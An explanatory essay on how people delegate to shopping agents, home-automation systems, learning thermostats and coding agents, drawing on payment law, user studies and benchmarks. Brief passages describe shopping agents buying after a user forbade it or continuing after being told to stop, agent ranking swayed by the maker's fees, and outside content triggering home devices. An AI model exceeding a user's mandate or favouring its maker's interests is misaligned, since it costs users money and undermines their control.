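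Both experiments used models from 2025, which companies have since replaced, so the sizes of these effects are probably out of date. People are also drawn to the top of a page, but a few models may make choices for millions of people, as with trading agents. Suppose eight kettles are equally good and each gets 125 of every 1,000 sales. If one moves to the top row and its share doubles, it gains 125 sales, though no buyer's wishes have changed and each of those purchases could comply with its mandate.

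The company behind the agent may have preferences too. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, Constantin reports. It charged merchants 4% of each sale through an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, according to Fortune (2026), and shelved that feature in early 2026. At the launch, OpenAI said that it ranked products purely by relevance and that the fee had no influence. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI considered whether each had Instant Checkout in deciding which to show, Fortune (2025) reported. This may have been for convenience, since the feature let users buy inside the chat, but a user couldn't have told from the receipt whether the reason was convenience or OpenAI's self-interest. Wagman wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as financial advisers do, with independent checks.

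### Who pays under American rules

American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Someone who adds a card to a wallet and tells an agent to shop has given it authority. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver. Neither rule covers the ink cartridge, which matched its description.

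The shirt is a harder case. The user had forbidden the purchase, but the shop saw a valid permission and could argue that the agent appeared to have authority. The rules predate shopping agents and don't settle which side is right.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E cover debit cards and bank transfers. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing is liable for at most $50. That limit can rise to $500 after two days, and further if the customer ignores a bank statement for 60 days. But a customer who gives someone else access to the account is liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person exceeds what the customer allowed. The commentary was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, and whether it extends to software is unsettled.

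Banks are now answering this question in their contracts. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated everything a customer's agent does as authorised, even when the agent exceeds its mandate, according to Realtid's Swedish article *Bankerna*. Customers must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof and produce it on request, and they remain liable until the bank is notified. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

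TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank's terms hold customers responsible even if somebody hacks the agent. A court may not enforce that clause, because the 1978 law voids agreements that waive customers' rights, and giving a password to an agent is not the same as giving it to a thief who hacks the agent.

These terms concern agents that log in to a bank account with the customer's password. The bank can't tell such an agent from the customer, and the agent can do anything the customer can. A payment token allows much less, and Visa ties its tokens to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. A user worried about large losses would therefore do better with a token than with a shared password.

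### Consent and strong authentication in Europe

EU law requires the payer's consent and strong authentication, but it doesn't require a person to approve each payment, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz notes. Consent can cover one payment or a series. Strong authentication means proving identity in two of three ways: with something the payer knows, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient.

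Approving headphones with a fingerprint on one's own phone can meet these conditions. Pre-approved purchases fit them less well because nobody knows the amount or the shop in advance. If the payer authenticated when setting up a mandate, a shop can collect later payments under it without a new check. The payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the mandate didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Again, this rule protects people against a wrong amount but not a wrong product.

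If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to show more than a record that somebody used the card or app. It must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the payer of fraud.

When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, the EU's right to return goods often helps the buyer more than any payment rule. Consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so nobody has to prove what the agent got wrong. The right doesn't cover flights, hotel bookings for fixed dates, or perishable food.

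| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss on an American credit card | Who probably bears it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the payment details | The card issuer, except for up to $50 | The bank, usually except for up to €50 |
| The shop sends different goods | The shop | The shop |
| The agent orders ink that doesn't fit | The buyer, unless the shop accepts returns | The buyer can return it, perhaps paying the postage |
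| The agent books flights for the wrong weekend | The buyer, unless the fare is refundable | The buyer, unless the fare is refundable |
| The agent buys after the user said not to | Unsettled | Unsettled, though the bank must prove consent |

Regulators have said little about the last three rows. In the week of the pizza trial, the FCA warned financial firms developing agents that existing rules apply to them, according to Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026). In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. The bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to find or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's order and the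 payment.

Wagman thinks the parties should settle liability in advance by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply, which was Calabresi's test for accidents. Her precedent is the arrival of chip cards, when card networks made whichever party hadn't adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule might make the agent's maker pay for the ink if the agent didn't ask which printer, and the user pay if it asked and got the wrong answer. Wagman doubts that private standards will produce such a rule, because everyone writing them would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

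### Few orders and closed doors

So far there are few agent purchases to examine. Uber told investors that during Halloween week outside agents booked four rides and placed about 500 food orders, or about one in 635,000 of its roughly 320 million rides and orders, as Xataka's *De unos 320 millones de viajes y pedidos de Uber* reports. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has counted a few hundred agent orders since such agents first appeared, and TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb also reported only hundreds. Meanwhile, Meta says that its agent Muse, launched on 8 September, has more than 10 million users and that many of them shop with it.

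Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, offered the explanation that telling an agent what you want may take longer than using the app, where booking a ride takes 50 seconds on average and repeating a favourite meal takes about 90. If he is right, agents should do better at slow tasks, such as comparing insurance or cancelling a subscription, where a wrong choice is also harder to notice.

Food delivery firms prefer customers to use the firms' own apps, and they can count only the agents they recognise. They may mistake an agent operating a customer's browser for the customer. Even so, the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

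There is less evidence about public opinion. According to Realtid, Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Wired that most people don't know what agents are. TechRadar reports that one in seven Britons fear an agent could get them into legal trouble. Neither finding shows what people would delegate after using an agent for a few months.

Low use partly reflects demand, but many companies also block agents. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its launch, citing privacy and security, while steering shoppers to its own assistant, according to Financial Express. United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Delta and Yelp also block agents, and that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab block those that try to log in as the customer.

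These companies have real security concerns, but they also have money at stake. An agent doesn't linger over adverts or buy on impulse at the checkout. Agents that moved customers' savings to better-paying accounts could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by National Law Review. If shops and banks admit only their own agents, buyers will get the kind of agent that sold the pizzas.

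### What disputes could show

Card networks already sort disputes by reason, such as fraud or goods that don't match their description. They could also record whether an agent made the purchase and add a reason for "the agent bought something I didn't ask for". The figures would need to include returns, because a buyer with the wrong ink will usually send it back before disputing the charge. Many people will keep a cheap item they didn't want, and a short question after delivery about whether the item was what the buyer wanted would catch some of those cases.

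When OpenAI introduces pre-approved purchases, it will have a good opportunity to randomly assign willing users either to approve each purchase or to set limits in advance, and to compare how often each group ends up with something it didn't want. Distinguishing a 1% rate of unwanted purchases from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 purchases in each group, which is roughly nine weeks of agent orders at Uber's Halloween rate. The same users' purchases without an agent would show how often people make unwanted purchases themselves.

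The cases would also need to be sorted by cause. If most unwanted purchases broke a condition the user had stated, better mandates and checks at the shop would prevent them. If most complied with everything the user signed, as the ink purchase did, more signatures wouldn't help, and agent makers would have to ask better questions or pay for returns.

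## Do easy interfaces lead people to hand over more than they mean to? Home automation

A wrong setting in an automated home can go unnoticed for a year, because the rooms stay comfortable and the energy bill doesn't show the waste separately, whereas someone whose agent buys the wrong ink finds out when the cartridge doesn't fit. Researchers who visit these households can therefore ask whether people know what they have handed over.

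Home control has become easier in three steps. With if-then rules, people write instructions such as "if it gets dark, turn on the porch light", often in a phone app. A learning thermostat works out a schedule from the times when people adjust the temperature. With a conversational assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa+ or Google's Gemini for Home, people say what they want in ordinary words, such as "have the house warm by six", and the assistant fills in the details.

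| Kind of control | What the person does | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Writes each rule | When an action ends, and how the rules affect each other |
| Learning thermostat | Turns the temperature up or down | Which adjustments it has stored as habits, and whether it has detected anyone at home |
| Conversational assistant | Makes a request | How it interpreted the request, and what it stored for later |

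### Heating that never turns off

People can hand over more than they mean to even when they write every if-then rule themselves. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 42 people online to write rules for an imaginary house. In one task, the thermostat had to stay off as much as possible, but go to 72°F (22°C) whenever it was below 40°F (4°C) outside. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six of them also wrote one to turn it off. Under the others' rules, the heating would come on during the first cold night and stay on into spring.

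Many people apparently read "if it is cold" as "for as long as it is cold". When researchers showed people a rule that turns up the thermostat if it is snowing, 36% expected the heating to turn off by itself when the snow stopped. But this kind of rule reacts to a change, such as the start of snow, so the heating stays on until another rule or a person turns it off. Some devices, such as coffee machines, add to the confusion because they stop by themselves, while others, such as lamps, stay on.

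In another task, participants had to write a rule that would send an email on days when they got to work by nine. Half wrote a rule that would work only if they arrived at exactly nine. Two-thirds were also willing to rely on a rule that unlocks the front door if the bell rings and the time is 3 pm to let in visitors expected at three, which would not work for visitors who came at five past.

None of the 42 participants had used IFTTT, the popular rule-writing service that the study imitated, and they couldn't watch their rules run. In a real house, somebody would probably notice that the heating was on in April, but they might still struggle to find the cause. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) showed 153 participants ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds made it harder to predict what the rule would do.

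### Two sensible rules and an open window

Rules can also interfere with each other by changing conditions in the room. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) gives the example of one rule that turns on a heater when the temperature drops below 10°C and another that opens a window when it rises above 28°C. Both rules are reasonable, but the heater can warm the room enough to trigger the second rule and open the window.

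Suppose the owner has also made the common mistake of writing no rule to turn the heater off. At eleven in the evening the room cools to 10 degrees and the heater comes on. If it warms the room by two degrees an hour, the room reaches 28 degrees at eight the next morning, and the window opens as the owner leaves for work. Cold air brings the room down to 14 degrees. The heater keeps running, and the window stays open because no rule closes it. By six in the evening, a six-kilowatt heater has used another 60 kilowatt-hours, and most of that heat has escaped through the window.

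An owner who comes home to an open window will probably try to fix the window rule, for example by adding the condition that the heater must be off. The window then stays shut, but the heater keeps heating the room past 28 degrees. A rule that turns the heater off at 20 degrees solves both problems, because the heater can then never warm the room enough to trigger the window rule.

*TAPFixer* (2024), which presents a tool for finding and repairing such faults, asked 23 people to write rules for a house with a given set of devices. They wrote 394 rules, about 17 each, and these produced a conflict among the window, the air conditioner, the heater and an electric blanket. The participants rarely added conditions or delays, although about half had professional experience in computer science.

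Seventeen rules make 136 pairs, more than most people would check, and some faults appear only when three rules interact. *SHACR* (2026) describes a flat with three rules for its entrance. A robot vacuum passes through the hall on its scheduled run and triggers the rule that registers somebody's presence, and the flat ends up unsecured even though each rule does what its author intended. The example is an illustration, not a reported burglary, but it shows why reading the rules one at a time may not be enough.

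### A thermostat that learned from a guest

A learning thermostat spares people from writing rules. The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, built a schedule from about a week of temperature adjustments and kept updating it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, a feature called Auto-Away switched to a setting for an empty house. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 American households that had bought a Nest. Ten of them also kept a diary for about three weeks.

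The participants often couldn't tell which of their adjustments the Nest would repeat. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the Nest added the change to the schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant couldn't tell whether the Nest had finished learning. A third deleted the temporary changes the Nest had stored, found that the Nest then stopped learning, and thought this was probably his own fault.

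Auto-Away was just as hard to follow. A software developer working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F (27°C) because the sensor hadn't detected him. He turned Auto-Away off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He left Auto-Away off anyway, since he expected it to go wrong again. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because Auto-Away failed to come on while people were out.

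Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight said its learning didn't work well. Most still liked it much better than their old thermostat. One woman had found her old controls so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer. The Nest's easier controls gave her more say over the temperature, although its learning made it harder to tell what the device would do next.

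Most of the people who were confident they had saved energy kept checking. One saw in the Nest's records that his air conditioning was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and it ran for six or seven. Yang and Newman noticed that this attention faded once people settled on a schedule.

### A year later

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest thermostat. Many of the 15 people they interviewed couldn't remember when they had last looked at their schedule. When the researchers asked them to check it during the interview, people in four of the nine households found that the Nest wasn't doing what they had thought.

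One of them was the developer who had once walked past his thermostat every hour. He now said, "It doesn't require me to babysit it." His records showed the air conditioning running on weekends while he was away. He had chosen 85°F (29°C) for when the house was empty on ordinary days, but the separate "Away" setting was 80°F, and he thought it had been since he installed the Nest. That default had cooled his empty house for about a year. Another couple believed that the Nest adjusted the temperature to their needs through the day, then found that one of their two thermostats had no schedule.

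A participant who hadn't checked his thermostat for about a year said, "I just have faith in it." When the interviewer asked why, he said that it was computerised and fancy, and lit up when he put his hand near it, none of which shows that it heated the house well.

People neglect the settings on ordinary thermostats too, so easy interfaces aren't the only reason. Yang and colleagues also followed 16 people with ordinary thermostats for three weeks. One regularly waited up to two hours for his house to cool because he had never found out how to use the button marked PRG. Another forgot to turn the heating back up when she came home, and realised only when her husband had complained of the cold two days running. But people who forget an ordinary thermostat know that nobody else is adjusting it, whereas the Nest's owners thought it was managing the settings for them.

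The follow-up was small, and people who agree to a second round of interviews may be unusually interested in their thermostats. In that case, other owners probably check theirs even less.

### Locked at 79 degrees

People can also forget what they have allowed a company to do. At the end of August 2022, with temperatures around 90°F (32°C), about 22,000 customers of the energy company Xcel in Colorado couldn't turn down their thermostats. They had joined Xcel's AC Rewards programme, which lets the company adjust thermostats on the hottest days to reduce the load on the grid. Boston 25 News reported that customers received $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. The lock lasted for hours, and some people said their homes reached 88°F (31°C). KNSI's *22,000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) attributes the energy emergency to the heat and the loss of a power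 plant.

One customer told the local station Denver7 that he could normally override such adjustments, but this time his thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (26°C). Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes the company's reply that "it's a voluntary program."

Xcel had a good reason for the lock, because an emergency measure of this kind only works if customers can't override it. If each of the 22,000 air conditioners draws three kilowatts, pausing them all saves 66 megawatts, but the saving disappears if everybody turns theirs back on when the house gets hot. The customers had also accepted money for taking part.

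But the programme was six years old, and Xcel had never locked the thermostats before. Customers who had overridden every earlier adjustment had learned to treat Xcel's control as optional. They had consented, but they probably remembered the terms as milder than they were. Denver7 found dozens of complaints on social media, which is very few out of 22,000 customers. The rest may have remembered the terms and accepted them, or not been home that afternoon.

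Xcel could easily have renewed customers' consent when it made the yearly $25 payment. It could have told them that in an emergency they might be unable to change the temperature for several hours, and asked whether they wanted to stay. Some would have left, and Xcel could have saved less power in an emergency, but it would have known how many people really accepted the lock. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly requires that an agent's permission expire unless the user renews it.

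### What assistants do with vague requests

*PEC-Home* (2026) describes how people who use a conversational assistant for a long time come to leave the room, device, operation and settings out of their commands. A request that begins as "set the bedroom heater to 20 degrees" might end up as "do the usual". The shorter command is convenient if the assistant remembers what is usual, but it gives the person no chance to notice if the usual setting has changed.

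Other requests depend on information that a transcript leaves out. Someone might say "turn that off" while pointing at a lamp, or ask for music in "my room". *OmniSmartHome* (2026) sorts requests by what identifies the device: its name, a gesture, a sound, the speaker's place in the room, or who is speaking. According to the paper, no earlier smart-home test included this kind of context, so scores on those tests don't show how well assistants handle it.

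*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Some requests are deliberately vague. If a user complains that the dining room feels like a steamer, the model should cool the room or ask what the user wants. If a user asks for the oven to heat up lunch, the model should ask for how long. A model fails if it acts when it should have asked, asks when it should have acted, or changes an unrelated device.

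The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 92.0% of the vague requests when it could look up the state of each device as it worked, but on 72.7% when it received a summary of the whole home and had to respond in one go. The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded on 91.3% with lookups and 61.3% without. The results suggest that, for vague requests, being able to check and respond in steps matters at least as much as knowing more about the home at the start.

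The invented payoffs for Horvitz's rule can help judge a 92% success rate, if each failure counts as a wrong action. A right action is again worth 1, and a question subtracts 0.1. Asking first is then better whenever a mistake subtracts more than 1.25, because 8% of 1.25 is 0.1. Turning on the wrong lamp probably does less harm than that, so the assistant should just act. Unlocking the front door for the wrong person or placing an unwanted order does far more harm, so it should ask. A single confirmation setting for the whole house would therefore either bother people about lamps or leave the door unprotected.

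The models did much worse when the user wanted something to happen later, such as turning off the hall light after fifteen minutes without motion in the kitchen. To succeed, a model had to store both the right trigger and the right action, and the best score was 70.7%. At that rate, an assistant that wrote 17 rules for a household, the average number in the TAPFixer study, would get about five wrong. People notice at once if the assistant turns on the wrong lamp, but a faulty rule does nothing until its trigger occurs, perhaps when nobody is home. Users also never see the rule unless they look for it, so they are in a worse position than people who misread their own rules.

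These scores should be read with caution. GPT-5 drafted the tasks, which people reviewed. It also judged some of the answers, and its judgements matched those of human experts in 98% of a sample of 200. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and would probably score higher. The researchers tested models in a simulator, not finished products, so the results don't show how often Alexa+ or Gemini for Home asks before it unlocks a door, changes the heating or buys something. Their makers decide that, and owners who want to know can start by checking the settings for locks and purchases.

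Not every action begins with somebody in the house, either, since researchers have shown that content from outside can trigger home devices.

### Standing permissions for coding agents

The best measurements of how permissions accumulate come from coding agents, because their makers can count the settings. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a standing permission to skip some prompts in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

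Many of these permissions are broader than they look. Only 5% of users had allowed every shell command, but another 43% had allowed something nearly equivalent, such as any command that starts Python, a programming language. A developer might write that rule so that Claude can run tests without asking, but it also lets Claude run a Python program that deletes the project. If both percentages refer to all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everybody who wrote a standing permission let Claude run nearly any shell command.

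The share could rise without people becoming more careless, because a permission stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it. If one user in a hundred writes a first permission each week and nobody removes one, the share rises by five points every five weeks with no change in behaviour, so the figures alone don't establish why permissions accumulate.

Anthropic published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people abandon prompts. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these permissions and sends the commands to the automatic checker. But the permissions stay in the file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who leaves it in December to approve commands personally may find that a rule from June still approves many of them automatically.

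### Informed trust and drift

Two people may have the same settings, one through informed trust and the other through drift. A person with informed trust knows what the machine may do and has a good reason to allow it. A person who has drifted never decided that the permission should grow or stay in place, and would be surprised to see it. A developer who allows Python commands on a spare computer, with everything backed up, may be showing informed trust, while the man who cooled an empty house every weekend had drifted.

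Maes's answer to Shneiderman applies here, since people are busy and may welcome having less to do. One Nest owner said the remote control meant she no longer had to remember to turn the temperature down. Another had stopped thinking about the thermostat because it had learned what his household liked, and said it was perhaps "almost working too well". Hardly anyone will miss knowing how to program a thermostat, whereas drivers who rely on directions may lose a skill they will one day need.

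Handing over control can also benefit people who don't follow the details. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports a trial of the Nest thermostat that two power agencies in Washington State ran from 2013 to 2015. Heat pumps ran less, and the average home saved a significant amount of energy. But savings varied widely between homes, and some people raised their temperature settings after the Nest was installed while others lowered them. An owner who never checks can't tell whether their own home is saving energy.

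The reply is strongest when a mistake wastes a few pounds' worth of electricity, and much weaker when it affects a front door or a customer database. It also assumes that people would accept the arrangement if they saw it. The man with the empty house is evidence against this, because he agreed, once he saw the setting, that 85°F made more sense. Another user learned in her interview that the Nest had been running while she was out. She said she might start checking it before she left, then quickly admitted that she wouldn't. It isn't clear whether she was content with the setting or just couldn't be bothered to change it.

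### Showing people their own settings

Yang and colleagues' follow-up interviews include most of the method for telling whether people hand over control because they trust the system or without meaning to. Researchers would first ask people to write down what they think their system does, including the temperature it keeps in an empty house, its standing rules, and the actions the assistant may take without asking. The researchers would then show people the real settings, offer an easy way to change each one, and come back a month later.

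| What the person believed | What they did after seeing the setting | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept it | Informed trust |
| Correct | Changed it | They had meant to change it and never got round to it |
| Wrong | Changed it | Drift |
| Wrong | Kept it | They don't mind, or changing it isn't worth the effort |

The last row needs an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign households either to permissions that continue until somebody cancels them or to permissions that lapse after three months unless somebody renews them with a single tap. People who value a permission should renew it. If most households in both groups accepted the default, the number of permissions in force would be weak evidence of what people want, and the choice of default would matter more than any explanation.

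Four of the study's nine households were surprised, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 400 households. A company with a coding agent could run a version of the study in weeks. It could randomly choose users who have written a broad permission, show them a sentence such as "this lets Claude run any Python program without asking", and count how many keep the permission.

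In a home, the researchers would also have to ask more than one person. In 15 of their 19 households, Yang and Newman interviewed only the person mainly in charge of the thermostat, and 18 of the 19 people in charge were men. One participant wrote his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from the rest of his family. His trust in the arrangement may have been well informed, but his family had to live with the temperatures he chose.
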